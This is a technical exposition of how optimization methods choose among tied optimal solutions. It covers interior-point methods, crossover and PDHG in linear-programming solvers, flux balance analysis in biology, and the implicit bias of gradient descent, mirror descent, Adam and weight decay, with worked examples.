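Repeating a constraint has the same effect on the endpoint as doubling the weight of its logarithm. Any positive weights $w_i$ define a weighted path through the condition $v_is_i=\mu w_i$. By the account in Gonzaga and Tapia, it ends at the point of the optimal face that maximizes

$$\sum_{i\in B}w_i\ln v_i.$$

In the example this gives z = w_z/(w_z + w_q), so weights of 9 for z and 1 for q put z at 0.9. Every point strictly inside the rectangle is the end of some weighted path. Interior-point methods therefore favor the center only because they weight all constraints equally.

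Affine scaling methods leave out the correction toward equal weights. The primal-dual version takes only predictor steps, and if these are very small, it follows the weighted path through its starting point. Suppose it starts at (0.2, 0.1, 0.8) with any positive, feasible dual slacks. The ratio of x to y stays constant, and so does the unmentioned variable z, even though its value is not at a bound. The method therefore approaches (2/3, 1/3, 0.8).

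I. I. Dikin's 1967 affine scaling method uses only the variables of the original problem. At each step, it rescales the variables so that they all equal 1 and moves in the direction of steepest improvement. The later long-step version goes a fixed fraction of the way to the boundary in that direction. Tsuchiya and Monteiro (1996), in *Superlinear convergence of the affine scaling algorithm*, summarize what others had proved about where the long-step version stops. If the fraction is at most 2/3, the variables converge to a point in the interior of the optimal face, which need not be its center, and the method's estimates of the dual slacks converge to the analytic center of the dual optimal face. For larger fractions, the estimates don't converge to that center in some known examples.

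Dikin's method also leaves z at 0.8 in the example, because neither z nor q appears in the objective. Unlike in the primal-dual version, x and y each grow at a rate proportional to their own square. With very small steps, the same starting point leads to about (0.84, 0.16, 0.8), so x's initial lead over y widens.

### Problems that are not linear

For linear programs, the path ends at the analytic center whenever it exists. This is not true of convex problems in general. McCormick and Witzgall give the following counterexample:

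$$\text{minimize } x_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_1\ge0,\quad 2-x_1\ge0,\quad x_2\ge0,\quad \sqrt{x_1x_2}\ge0.$$

The optimal set is the segment where x₂ = 0 and x₁ is between 0 and 2. Two constraints, x₂ ≥ 0 and the one with the square root, are tight on the whole segment, so they are left out of the product, and the center is at x₁ = 1. But the path ends at x₁ = 6/5. While x₂ is positive, the logarithm of the square root adds ½ ln x₁ to the barrier, and this extra weight on x₁ remains as x₂ goes to zero. In a linear program, a constraint that is tight on the entire optimal face has no such lasting effect.

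Another of their examples minimizes the sum of the distances to (−1, 0) and (1, 0), with x₂ between 0 and 1. Every point on the segment between the two is optimal. The constraint functions are constant along this segment, so they don't favor any optimal point, and each one counts as an analytic center. The central path still converges to the midpoint, (0, 0), because of the objective's shape just above the segment, where it is strictly convex.

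The same failure occurs in semidefinite programs, where a symmetric matrix X with no negative eigenvalues replaces the nonnegative variables. The dual slack is also a matrix, S, and complementarity means XS = 0. Complementarity is strict if all eigenvalues of X + S are positive. The counting argument shows that every linear program has a strictly complementary pair, but some semidefinite programs have none.

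*On the central path of semidefinite optimization* (2021) explains that the central path ends at the analytic center if a strictly complementary pair exists. Otherwise, it may end elsewhere. *Complete Facial Reduction in One Step for Spectrahedra* (2017) includes an example for a closely related path, which loosens the constraints by an amount that shrinks to zero. In that example, one matrix entry is 0.5 at the analytic center but 0.6 at the limit of the path.

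The central path still converges to some optimal solution in these cases, but *Error Bounds and Limiting Behavior of Weighted Paths* (Lu and Monteiro, 2004) reported that researchers had only partly described which one. The path extends smoothly to μ = 0 under strict complementarity, but *Ramification of Weighted Central Paths and Super-linear Interior-Point Methods for Semi-definite Optimization* (2026) notes that without it, the path's rate of change can grow without limit as μ approaches zero. A solver that stops at a very small μ may then still be some distance from the path's endpoint.

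## What linear-programming software returns in practice

Linear-programming solvers usually simplify the model first, then run one or more algorithms, such as the simplex method or an interior-point method, and often move the result to a corner afterward. Each step can change which of several optimal solutions the user gets.

A 2019 thread on a MATLAB user forum, *Does function linprog by interior point method have crossover process to obtain a basic solution?*, contains a problem much like the earlier example, which is to maximize x + y subject to x + y ≤ 5, with x and y between 0 and 5. An old interior-point algorithm in MATLAB returned (2.5, 2.5), the middle of the optimal edge. When a contributor added random noise of about one ten-millionth to the objective's coefficients, the same algorithm almost always returned (5, 0) or (0, 5). In his tests, MATLAB's newer interior-point algorithm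 always returned a corner, but another user found a small problem for which it did not return one. A software update can therefore change the answer even if the model stays the same.

### Presolve and parallel runs

Nearly every solver begins with presolve, which tries to make the model smaller. The main algorithm works on the smaller model, and the solver then maps the solution back to the original model (Rothberg, 2026, *Empirical Asymptotic Runtime Analysis of Linear Programming Algorithms*).

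In the wedge example, z appears only in its own limits, 0 ≤ z ≤ 1. Presolve can delete it because its value affects nothing else. The solver still has to report a value for z, and any number from 0 to 1 would be correct, so it needs a convention, such as using the lower limit. The main algorithm then has no influence on z, so an interior-point method returns z = 0 under this convention, although its own rule would give 1/2. Presolve can also merge x and y, which have identical coefficients everywhere, into a single variable for their sum. The solver then needs another convention to split the sum back into x and y.

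Many solvers can also run several algorithms at once and stop when the first one finishes. The *Parameter Reference* for Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, notes that which algorithms run depends on how many processor threads are available, so the result may depend on the computer. It also warns that repeated parallel runs of one model with whole-number variables may give slightly different results if there are several optimal solutions.

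### Crossover

Crossover turns an optimal solution that is not a corner into one that is, as the proof of the vertex theorem does. Users want a corner because it comes with a basis. According to Rothberg, a basis gives very accurate solutions, describes them compactly, and lets the simplex method restart quickly after a small change to the model.

Rothberg (2025), in *Backing PDHG into a Corner*, divides crossover into four phases. For a problem with m equations, they work as follows:

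1. The solver chooses m variables as a starting basis. Some of the remaining variables may still be away from their bounds, and some basic variables may have nonzero reduced costs. Both are called superbasic.
2. In the dual push phase, it removes the nonzero reduced costs of basic variables one at a time.
3. In the primal push phase, it moves each nonbasic variable that is away from its bounds to a bound, while the basic variables adjust to keep the equations true. If a basic variable reaches a bound first, the two variables trade places in the basis.
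4. In the cleanup phase, the simplex method repairs any violations that remain, for instance because the starting solution was inaccurate.

At the center of the optimal rectangle, x, y, z and the slack q = 1 − z all equal 1/2. A corner of this problem can have only two nonzero variables, so crossover needs two primal pushes. If the starting basis is x and q, pushing y to 0 raises x to 1, and pushing z to 0 raises q to 1, which gives the corner (1, 0, 0). If the starting basis is y and z, crossover ends at (0, 1, 1). The interior-point solution is equally far from all four corners, and the choice of basis determines which one crossover returns. Gurobi can build this basis in two ways, a quick one and a slower one that is often more stable numerically, so this setting breaks ties between optimal corners, as a pivot rule does.

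By default, Gurobi chooses a crossover strategy automatically, and users can turn crossover off to get the interior solution. Xpress also defaults to an automatic setting for linear programs, according to FICO's manual page *CROSSOVER*. It skips crossover by default on problems with a quadratic objective, whose optimum need not be a corner. CPLEX does the same, according to IBM's *barrier crossover algorithm*.

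### PDHG

The simplex method and interior-point methods both solve systems of linear equations as they run, which can take too much time or memory on very large problems. The primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG) avoids solving these systems. It mostly multiplies vectors by the coefficient matrix A and its transpose, which graphics processors do quickly. The solver PDLP is based on PDHG. *First-Order Methods for Linear Programming* (Lu, 2024) reports that an internal version of PDLP at Google has solved problems with as many as 92 billion nonzero coefficients.

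For the problem of maximizing c·v subject to Av = b and v ≥ 0, PDHG looks for a saddle point of

$$L(v,u)=c^\top v-u^\top(Av-b).$$

The variables v should make L as large as possible, and the multipliers u should make it as small as possible. At a saddle point, v solves the linear program and u solves its dual. With step size η, each iteration computes

$$v_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;v_k+\eta(c-A^\top u_k)\big),$$

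$$u_{k+1}=u_k+\eta\big(A(2v_{k+1}-v_k)-b\big).$$

The multipliers act as prices. A variable increases if its coefficient in the objective exceeds the cost of what it uses, and a price rises if the left side of its equation exceeds the right side. The term 2v_{k+1} − v_k extrapolates one step beyond v_{k+1}. Without this extrapolation, the iterates can spiral outward, as Lu shows on a problem with one variable and one multiplier.

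Neither update contains anything that favors the center or a corner, so the result depends on the starting point. If the solver applies the limits on z directly and presolve has not removed it, no equation contains z, and its value never changes. If the model has the slack q and the equation z + q = 1, both variables have objective coefficient zero and the same price. They therefore change by the same amount at each step, and their difference stays constant unless one of them is cut off at zero. With all multipliers and q starting at zero, the results are:

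| Starting value of z | Final z, limits applied directly | Final z, with slack q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

More generally, PDHG ends fairly close to where it starts. *A New Crossover Algorithm for LP Inspired by the Spiral Dynamic of PDHG* (Liu and Lu, 2024) uses the fact that, for a small enough step size, applying the update to two points never increases the distance between them, in a measure that combines v and u. The update also leaves every optimal pair unchanged, so the iterates never move farther from any optimal pair. If the nearest optimal pair is at distance d from the start, the endpoint is also within d of that pair, and hence within 2d of the start. *A Barrier Primal Dual Hybrid Gradient Method for Solving Linear Programming Problems* (Zhou, Cipolla and Vuong, 2026) gives the standard result that such a sequence converges to a single point if all its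 accumulation points are optimal.

The endpoint is not always the optimal solution nearest the start. PDLP makes the endpoint harder to predict because it adds presolve, rescales the problem, and restarts from averages of earlier iterates. Rescaling changes how much each variable counts toward the distance, so it can change the endpoint.

PDHG is also less accurate than the older methods. On 43 benchmark problems in Rothberg's 2026 paper, the largest constraint violation averaged about 10⁻¹⁰ for the simplex method, 10⁻⁸ for an interior-point method without crossover, and 10⁻⁴ for PDHG without crossover. Gurobi passes PDHG's solution to crossover by default and so returns a corner, but FICO's solver leaves crossover off after PDHG and usually returns some other optimal point.

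### Choosing with a second objective

A modeler who cares which optimal solution comes back can state a second objective. The two-stage method first solves the original problem and records its best value, f*. It then solves

$$\text{maximize } d^\top v\quad\text{subject to}\quad Av=b,\quad v\ge 0,\quad c^\top v=f^*,$$

where d contains the coefficients of the second objective. In practice, the last constraint allows for a small rounding error.

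In the example, the first stage gives f* = 1. Minimizing z subject to x + y = 1 in the second stage gives z = 0 but leaves x and y tied. A third stage that maximizes x gives (1, 0, 0). A ranked list of objectives is called lexicographic because a later objective matters only when the earlier ones tie, like later letters in alphabetical order. The second objective can also be nonlinear. For example, minimizing (z − 0.8)² gives z = 0.8, a value that no corner has.

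Adding a weighted second objective to the first can have the same effect, but unlike the two-stage method, this requires a weight small enough not to reduce the first objective.

Rothberg found that PDHG solutions typically needed as many primal pushes in crossover as interior-point solutions, and he used a second stage to move them toward a corner. He selected 63 large models on which PDHG had left many variables away from their bounds. He fixed every variable whose reduced cost differed from zero by more than 10⁻⁶, which kept the solution close to the optimal face. He then replaced the objective's coefficients with random ones and continued the PDHG run. A random linear objective almost never has ties, so the second stage leads toward a corner.

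The second stage finished within the one-hour limit on 54 of the models. On those, the geometric means were:

| Measure | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Primal pushes, after versus before | 0.005 |
| Crossover time, after versus before | 0.12 |
| PDHG iterations, second stage versus first | 3.96 |
| Total solution time, after versus before | 2.07 |

The number of pushes fell by a factor of about 200, but the total time doubled. Only about a fifth of the models became faster to solve. The averages exclude the nine models on which the second stage timed out.

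Rothberg suggests that PDHG is fast when the optimal face is large because it can converge to any point on the face, which is a much larger target than a particular corner. As evidence, he reports that PDHG was about twice as fast as an interior-point method on the 63 models but only about as fast on 64 other hard models. PDHG ran on a graphics processor and the interior-point method on an ordinary processor, so the ratios are not a fair comparison of the algorithms, but the difference between the two sets of models still fits his explanation.

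### Flux balance analysis

In biology, ties among optimal solutions can change a study's conclusions. Flux balance analysis predicts how fast each chemical reaction in a cell runs. The variables are these rates, called fluxes. The constraints limit individual fluxes and require the cell to produce each internal substance as fast as it consumes it. The objective is usually to maximize growth. *An improved algorithm for flux variability analysis* (Kenefake, Armingol and colleagues, 2022) states that the optimal solution is typically not unique.

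Flux variability analysis finds the range of each flux by holding growth at its maximum, or slightly below, and then minimizing and maximizing each flux in turn. It is the two-stage method with a different second objective each time. *Escher-FBA* gives an example for a small model of the bacterium *E. coli* near maximal growth. The flux through one reaction in the main sugar-breakdown pathway can only vary between 15.44 and 16.68 units. The flux through a reaction in a side pathway, the glyoxylate shunt, can vary between 0 and 2.64, so the model doesn't determine whether that pathway is active.

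The ranges depend strongly on how close to optimal the growth must be. In a model of a heat-loving microbe from *Genome-Scale Reconstruction and Analysis of the Metabolic Network in the Hyperthermophilic Archaeon Sulfolobus Solfataricus*, 79 reactions could vary at maximal growth, and 352 could vary when growth only had to reach 95 percent of the maximum.

Separate ranges also don't show which combinations are possible. On the optimal rectangle, x and y each range from 0 to 1, but they must add up to 1. Loghmani, Veith and colleagues (2022) therefore sampled whole solutions in *Inspecting the Solution Space of Genome-Scale Metabolic Models*. They fixed each flux that could vary at ten random values within its range, solving the growth problem again each time.

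*Enterococcus faecalis* is a bacterium that can ferment sugar into lactate or into a mixture of ethanol, formate and acetate. In models without experimental data in the constraints, the optimal solutions ranged from producing only lactate to producing none, all with the same growth rate. Specifying the nutrients in the medium ruled out solutions without lactate, but many solutions still produced only lactate, whereas the real bacteria produce a mixture of products. Adding measured rates of uptake and production resolved this ambiguity for the normal strain.

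For a mutant strain, even those measurements left a wide range of solutions, from almost pure lactate to less than half lactate. The software's first solution sent slightly more than half of the carbon to lactate, which agreed with the experiments, so a study that stopped there would have counted it as a successful prediction. Among the sampled solutions, only 2.8 percent of the ethanol values, 7.9 percent of the formate values and 50 percent of the acetate values were within 10 percent of the measurements. These percentages depend on the sampling method, which doesn't cover the optimal set evenly, but they show that the first solution agreed with the experiments partly by luck.

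Ties can cause further trouble in simulations over time, because each solution changes the conditions for the next one. Gomez, Höffner and Barton (2014), in *DFBAlab*, simulated algae and yeast growing together and ranked each species' objectives, with growth ahead of all the fluxes that affect the shared medium. In one run, a lower-ranked objective made the algae release as much oxygen as possible and consume as little as possible. When they reversed that objective in a second run, the yeast concentration at the start of the repeating daily cycle fell from 1.10 to 0.71 grams per liter, and the ethanol concentration rose from 8.21 to 17.32 millimoles per liter. Gomez and colleagues consider the reversed version unrealistic because it lets the algae take up unlimited hydrogen ions from the water, but maximizing growth alone does not exclude it.

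The choice sometimes matters less. *Dynamic metabolic modelling of overproduced protein secretion in Streptomyces lividans using adaptive DFBA*, a study of another bacterium, reports that different ways of solving the growth problem sometimes gave different fluxes at a given moment, but the simulations soon converged again. The study does not show the data for this comparison.

After maximizing growth, another simulator, *μBialSim*, looks for a solution with small total flux, since high fluxes require the cell to make more enzymes. It then adjusts that solution to be as close as possible to the one from the previous time step, which prevents the simulated cell from switching back and forth between equally good pathways.

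## Gradient descent on linear models and the solution nearest the start

When a linear model has more weights than training examples, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point. *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent* (Sun, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2023) traces this result to work from 1996 and possibly earlier. The proof takes only a few lines and explains why Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, follows a different rule.

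### Why every update stays in the row space

Let each row of a matrix X be the input of one training example, and let b list the desired outputs. The squared-error loss and its gradient are

$$L(w)=\tfrac12\|Xw-b\|^2,\qquad \nabla L(w)=X^\top(Xw-b).$$

The gradient is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's current error on that example. Every update therefore lies in the row space of X, the set of all weighted sums of training inputs, and so does the total movement after any number of updates. If the method converges to a perfect fit, then $w_\infty=w_0+X^\top a$ for some list of coefficients a. Substituting this into $Xw_\infty=b$ gives $XX^\top a=b-Xw_0$. If the training inputs are linearly independent, this equation has exactly one solution, so

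$$w_\infty=w_0+X^+(b-Xw_0),\qquad X^+=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}.$$

The matrix $X^+$ is the pseudo-inverse of X.

To see that this is the nearest perfect fit, take any other perfect fit w′. Both produce the same outputs on the training examples, so w′ − w∞ is perpendicular to every training input. The movement w∞ − w₀ is a sum of training inputs, so the two differences are perpendicular, and by the Pythagorean theorem

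$$\|w'-w_0\|^2=\|w'-w_\infty\|^2+\|w_\infty-w_0\|^2.$$

The distance from w₀ to w′ is therefore larger than the distance to w∞.

Gruber and Avron (2024), in *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias*, derive the limit by tracking the error at each step. Along a direction in which X has singular value σ (the factor by which X stretches that direction), each step multiplies the error by 1 − ησ². The method converges if the step size η is below 2/σ² for the largest σ. Directions perpendicular to all the inputs have σ = 0, so their factor is 1 and the error along them stays the same. Training to convergence therefore removes the part of w₀ inside the row space and keeps the rest.

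A user can choose among the perfect fits by choosing where gradient descent starts. Starting from zero gives the perfect fit with the smallest Euclidean length. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (Lafon and Thomas, 2021) shows that every perfect fit has the form $X^+b+(I-X^+X)u$ for some vector $u$. Gradient descent reaches this point when it starts from $u$, so every perfect fit can be reached from some starting point.

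Gunasekar and colleagues note that the argument also holds for losses other than squared error that reach zero only at the right output, for updates computed from random subsets of the examples, and, when descent starts at zero, for momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one.

The argument works only if the row space narrows the solutions to one. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − output) for an example whose correct label is positive, is zero for every output of at least 1. Sun and colleagues use it on three examples with inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), starting from (−1, −2, −3). Gradient descent stops at (1, 2, 1) with a step size of 2 and at (2, 1, 3) with a step size of 3. The nearest solution is (1, 1, 1). The row space here is the whole space, so it contains all three points, and the argument cannot be used to predict which one gradient descent will reach.

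### The rectangle example as a loss

The linear program from the first section asked for x + y as large as possible, with a limit of 1. The corresponding loss is

$$L(x,y,z)=\tfrac12(x+y-1)^2,\qquad \nabla L=(x+y-1)\,(1,1,0).$$

At the starting point (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the sum x + y is 0.3 too small. Every update is a multiple of (1, 1, 0), so x and y each increase by 0.15 overall, and the limit is (0.75, 0.25, 0.3). The loss doesn't depend on z or on the difference x − y, so they stay at 0.3 and 0.5.

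Here σ² = 2, so any step size below 1 works. With η = 0.5, the first step reaches the solution. With η = 0.1, the error shrinks by a fifth at each step, and with η = 0.9, each step overshoots the solution. All three runs converge to the same point. By contrast, the simplex method returned z = 0 or 1, and interior-point methods returned 1/2.

The loss does not limit individual variables, so gradient descent can end outside the rectangle. For example, if it starts at (1.5, 0.1, 0.3), it ends at (1.2, −0.2, 0.3).

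With gradient descent, small changes to the problem have small effects on the solution. If the training input is (1, 1, 0.001) instead of (1, 1, 0), z slightly affects the output, and gradient descent moves it from 0.3 to 0.30015. In the linear program, by contrast, adding 0.001z to the objective could send z to the end of its range.

Suppose the training set contains the input (1, 1, 0) with output 1 and the input (1, 1, 0.001) with output 1.001. Only z = 1 fits both. The nearest-solution formula still holds, but because z barely affects the second output, the relevant singular value is very small. With a step size of 0.25, gradient descent needs about eight million steps to cover 63 percent of the distance to the solution. The loss drops to about one ten-millionth almost at once, while z is still near 0.3. Stopping training when the loss looks negligible therefore leaves z close to its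 starting value, even though the data determine z completely.

Which solution is nearest also depends on the units. If the modeler measures x in grams instead of kilograms, the output becomes 0.001x + y, so a one-unit change in y affects the output a thousand times as much as a one-unit change in x. Gradient descent then corrects the output almost entirely by changing y, and it ends at about (0.6, 0.4, 0.3) when x is converted back to kilograms.

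### Mirror descent and other measures of distance

Mirror descent generalizes gradient descent by replacing Euclidean distance with another measure. The user picks a strictly convex function ψ, called the potential, and the method applies the gradient step to ∇ψ(w) instead of w:

$$\nabla\psi(w_{t+1})=\nabla\psi(w_t)-\eta\,\nabla L(w_t).$$

The matching measure of distance is the Bregman divergence,

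$$D_\psi(w,w')=\psi(w)-\psi(w')-\nabla\psi(w')^\top(w-w'),$$

which is the height of ψ at w above the plane that touches ψ at w′. For ψ(w) = ½‖w‖² it equals half the squared Euclidean distance, and the method is ordinary gradient descent.

Gunasekar and colleagues prove that if mirror descent converges to a perfect fit, it is the one with the smallest divergence from the start. The proof is the earlier one with a substitution. Now ∇ψ(w∞) − ∇ψ(w₀) lies in the row space, so it is perpendicular to the difference between any two perfect fits. This gives a version of the Pythagorean theorem:

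$$D_\psi(w',w_0)=D_\psi(w',w_\infty)+D_\psi(w_\infty,w_0).$$

The most common alternative potential is the negative entropy, $\psi(w)=\sum_i (w_i\log w_i-w_i)$, for positive weights. Its gradient is the logarithm, so the update multiplies each weight instead of adding to it:

$$w_{i,t+1}=w_{i,t}\,\exp\!\big(-\eta\,\nabla_i L(w_t)\big).$$

In the example, x and y always have the same gradient, so the update multiplies them by the same factor and their ratio stays at 6 to 1. The gradient for z is zero, so z stays at 0.3. The limit is (6/7, 1/7, 0.3), or about (0.857, 0.143, 0.3). The primal-dual affine scaling method also kept this ratio constant.

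| Endpoint from (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | Euclidean distance | Entropy divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent: (0.75, 0.25, 0.3) | 0.212 | 0.096 |
| Multiplicative update: (0.857, 0.143, 0.3) | 0.261 | 0.057 |

When two lists of positive numbers each add up to 1, the entropy divergence between them is the KL divergence.

If the multiplicative update starts near zero, it favors solutions in which most weights are tiny. Malitsky and Posch (2025), in *Entropic Mirror Descent for Linear Systems*, explain this by rewriting the limit. For a start with all weights equal to $e^{-k}$, the method returns the nonnegative perfect fit that minimizes the sum of the weights plus 1/k times the negative entropy. As k grows, the second term fades and a linear program remains. For the data point with input (1, 2) and output 1, the results are:

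| Start | Limit of the multiplicative update |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.25) |
| (0.001, 0.001) | (0.022, 0.489) |
| (0.000001, 0.000001) | (0.0007, 0.4996) |

The limit approaches (0, 1/2), a corner of the set of nonnegative solutions. So a method can end up almost at a corner because of where it starts, even if none of its steps is designed to find corners.

Choosing a step size is harder for this rule than for gradient descent. Malitsky and Posch point out that no fixed step size works for all desired outputs. With one weight, an input of 1, a desired output of b and a step size of η, each update near the solution multiplies the error by about 1 − ηb, so the method becomes unstable when ηb exceeds 2. They prove convergence for a step size that adapts during the run.

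Approximating the mirror descent update can also change which solution it reaches. Natural gradient descent with the same geometry multiplies each weight by 1 − ηg instead of exp(−ηg), where g is the gradient for that weight. On the loss (x + 2y − 1)²/2, the gradient at (1, 1) is (2, 4), so one step of size 0.2 from there lands on (0.6, 0.2). This fits perfectly, but mirror descent from the same start ends at a different perfect fit, (0.5, 0.25). Gunasekar and colleagues use this data point to show that the endpoint of natural gradient descent depends on the step size unless the steps are infinitesimal.

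### Sign descent and Adam

Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount η, using only the sign of each gradient entry. On the loss (x + 2y − 1)²/2, the gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent from zero stays on the line through zero and (1, 2), which is the row space, and ends at (0.2, 0.4). Sign descent from zero moves x and y equally and, if its steps shrink over time, converges to (1/3, 1/3). This point is outside the row space and has the smallest maximum weight of all perfect fits.

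Adam behaves similarly. It keeps a running average $\hat m$ of the gradient and a running average $\hat v$ of the squared gradient for each weight, both corrected for their start at zero, and updates

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon},$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step $\hat m$ is the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ its absolute value, so Adam takes a sign step. In the example the gradients for x and y keep the proportion 1 to 2 throughout, and dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ cancels it. Adam therefore also ends at (1/3, 1/3), apart from the tiny effect of ε.

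Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, prove a more general version. If some perfect fit is proportional to the signs of the entries of $X^\top b$, then Adam and two related methods, AdaGrad and RMSProp, all converge to it from zero. They use this to build a classification problem in which the choice of optimizer decides everything:

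- The first feature of each example equals its label, 1 or −1.
- The next two features are always 1.
- Each example also has features that no other example shares, one if its label is 1 and five if it is −1.

When positive examples are in the majority, the adaptive methods give the first three features equal weight τ. A new example has none of the private features from training, so the model's output is τ(y + 2), where y is the label. This is always positive, so the model labels every new example as positive. Gradient descent starts from the same point and fits the training data equally well, but it makes no errors on new data as long as the number of positive training examples is more than a third of the number of negative ones.

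The example is extreme by design, and adaptive methods don't always do worse than gradient descent. *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) compares the methods on 100 random problems in each of several settings. Gradient descent reached the perfect fit with the smallest norm. Adam and a variant of AdaGrad did not, but they predicted new data better more often than not.

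For most problems, no simple formula describes where such methods stop. Sign descent, with each step scaled by the total size of the gradient, belongs to a family called steepest descent, which can measure step length in any norm. Even with infinitesimal steps, these methods can miss the perfect fit nearest the start in their own norm, as Gunasekar and colleagues show in an example with three weights and two data points.

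### Which unmentioned variables Adam preserves

A weight whose gradient is always zero does not move under Adam, because $\hat m$ stays at zero. But Adam can change a combination of weights that does not affect the loss. For example, moving along the direction (2, −1) changes 2x − y but leaves the loss (x + 2y − 1)²/2 unchanged. Starting from zero, gradient descent keeps 2x − y at 0, but Adam moves it to 1/3.

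Adam is also sensitive to very small gradients. In the three-variable example, with the usual start at (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the final values of z are:

| Training input | Gradient descent | Sign descent or Adam |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (1, 1, 0.001) | 0.30015 | 0.45 |

With the second input, z has a thousandth of the influence of x or y, but Adam moves it just as far. An exact zero is therefore very different from a small number, as it was in linear programming. In neural networks, few weights have gradients of exactly zero. Gradient descent on a linear model does not move the weights perpendicular to the training inputs, but Adam does not have this guarantee.

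### Weight decay and noise

Most pretraining runs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step whether or not it affects the loss. In AdamW, the standard version of Adam with weight decay, the update is

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon},$$

where λ sets the strength of the decay. If decay runs long enough, it replaces the nearest-solution rule. Gradient descent with decay on the three-variable example shrinks both z and x − y toward zero, so for small λ the final answer is close to (1/2, 1/2, 0) from any start.

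Fine-tuning is usually far too short for this. A weight with zero gradient ends at

$$w_T=w_0\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\eta_t\lambda)\approx w_0\,\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\Big),$$

so only the product of λ and the summed step sizes matters. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) describes a fine-tuning run of 957 steps with a peak step size of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a linear schedule. If the step size falls to zero, the sum is about 0.0096. *Reasoning Core* (2026) uses the same peak with λ = 0.01, and *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) gives 0.1 as the standard default in pretraining. The table applies both values to the 957-step run and compares it with much longer ones.

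| Run | λ | Loss of size with zero gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 957 steps | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| Fine-tuning, 957 steps | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Further training of GPT-2, 1.2 million steps | 0.1 | 48% |
| Pretraining, 200 billion tokens | 0.1 | 85% |

The GPT-2 settings come from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), and the calculation assumes that weight decay worked as in AdamW. The pretraining settings come from *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), which lowers λ to 10⁻⁷ for fine-tuning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets weight decay to zero, as does *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), which copies the official fine-tuning settings of the open model Olmo 3.

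*Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 1/(ηλ) as roughly the number of steps over which AdamW averages its updates. With a learning rate of η = 2 × 10⁻⁵ and weight decay of λ = 0.01, that is five million steps. Weight decay therefore shrinks the pretrained weights very little during fine-tuning, though gradients can still change them.

How software applies weight decay matters more than the value of λ. If the penalty ½λ‖w‖² is part of the loss, a weight with no other gradient has the gradient λw. Adam divides this gradient by its own size, so the weight moves toward zero by about η per step, almost regardless of λ. Over the 957-step run, z would fall from 0.3 to about 0.29. A weight of 0.02 would lose nearly half its size, compared with at most 0.1 percent under AdamW.

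A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. If a word never occurs in the fine-tuning data, its input embedding has zero gradient, unless the model also uses the same numbers to score its outputs. These embeddings are the clearest example of idle weights in language models. *Olmo 3* (2025) applies no weight decay to embeddings.

Noise affects which solution gradient descent reaches only if it changes the idle weight, z. Choosing random examples for each step makes the path irregular but leaves z unchanged, because every update is still a sum of training inputs. Random noise added directly to the weights makes z drift, typically by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of steps, so noise of size 10⁻⁵ per step adds up to about 0.0003 after 957 steps.

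### Separable classification

The nearest-solution rule requires a solution to exist, and in classification there may be none. The logistic loss on an example with input x and label b, which is 1 or −1, is log(1 + exp(−b w·x)). It decreases as b w·x grows but never reaches zero. If some weights classify every training example correctly, the data are called separable, and scaling those weights up always lowers the loss. The optimal set is then empty and the weights grow without bound under gradient descent, so we ask instead which direction they grow in.

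Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that from any start, with a small enough step size,

$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w\|w\|^2\ \text{ subject to } b_n\,w^\top x_n\ge 1\text{ for all }n.$$

The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector ŵ is the maximum-margin separator, whose boundary is as far as possible from the closest training example. The weights approach this direction because the gradient for each example shrinks exponentially as its output grows. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary contribute noticeably to the gradient, and the weights grow along a combination of those inputs.

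The start loses its influence on the direction, but very slowly. The loss falls like 1/t, and the error in the direction falls only like 1/log t. A single example with input (1, 1, 0) and a positive label shows what happens to an unmentioned variable. With the closely related loss exp(−(x + y)) and a step size of 0.1, the weights are approximately:

| Steps | (x, y, z) | z divided by the length of the weights |
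|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | (2.9, 2.4, 0.3) | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | (6.4, 5.9, 0.3) | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000,000 | (9.8, 9.3, 0.3) | 0.02 |

The updates still lie in the row space, so z stays at 0.3 and x − y stays at 0.5. Their share of the total shrinks only because x + y keeps growing. The maximum-margin theorem therefore does not mean that training removes components that don't affect the loss. If another task depends only on z, its output is the same after a billion steps as at the start.

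Steepest descent is easier to characterize in separable classification than in regression. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes, it maximizes the margin in its own norm from any start. The solution Adam reaches depends on ε and on how the run uses the data. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) analyzes runs that use all examples at every step. While the gradients are much larger than ε, Adam acts like sign descent and approaches the maximum margin in the max norm, which measures weights by their largest entry in absolute value. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, it acts like gradient descent and eventually approaches the Euclidean maximum margin.

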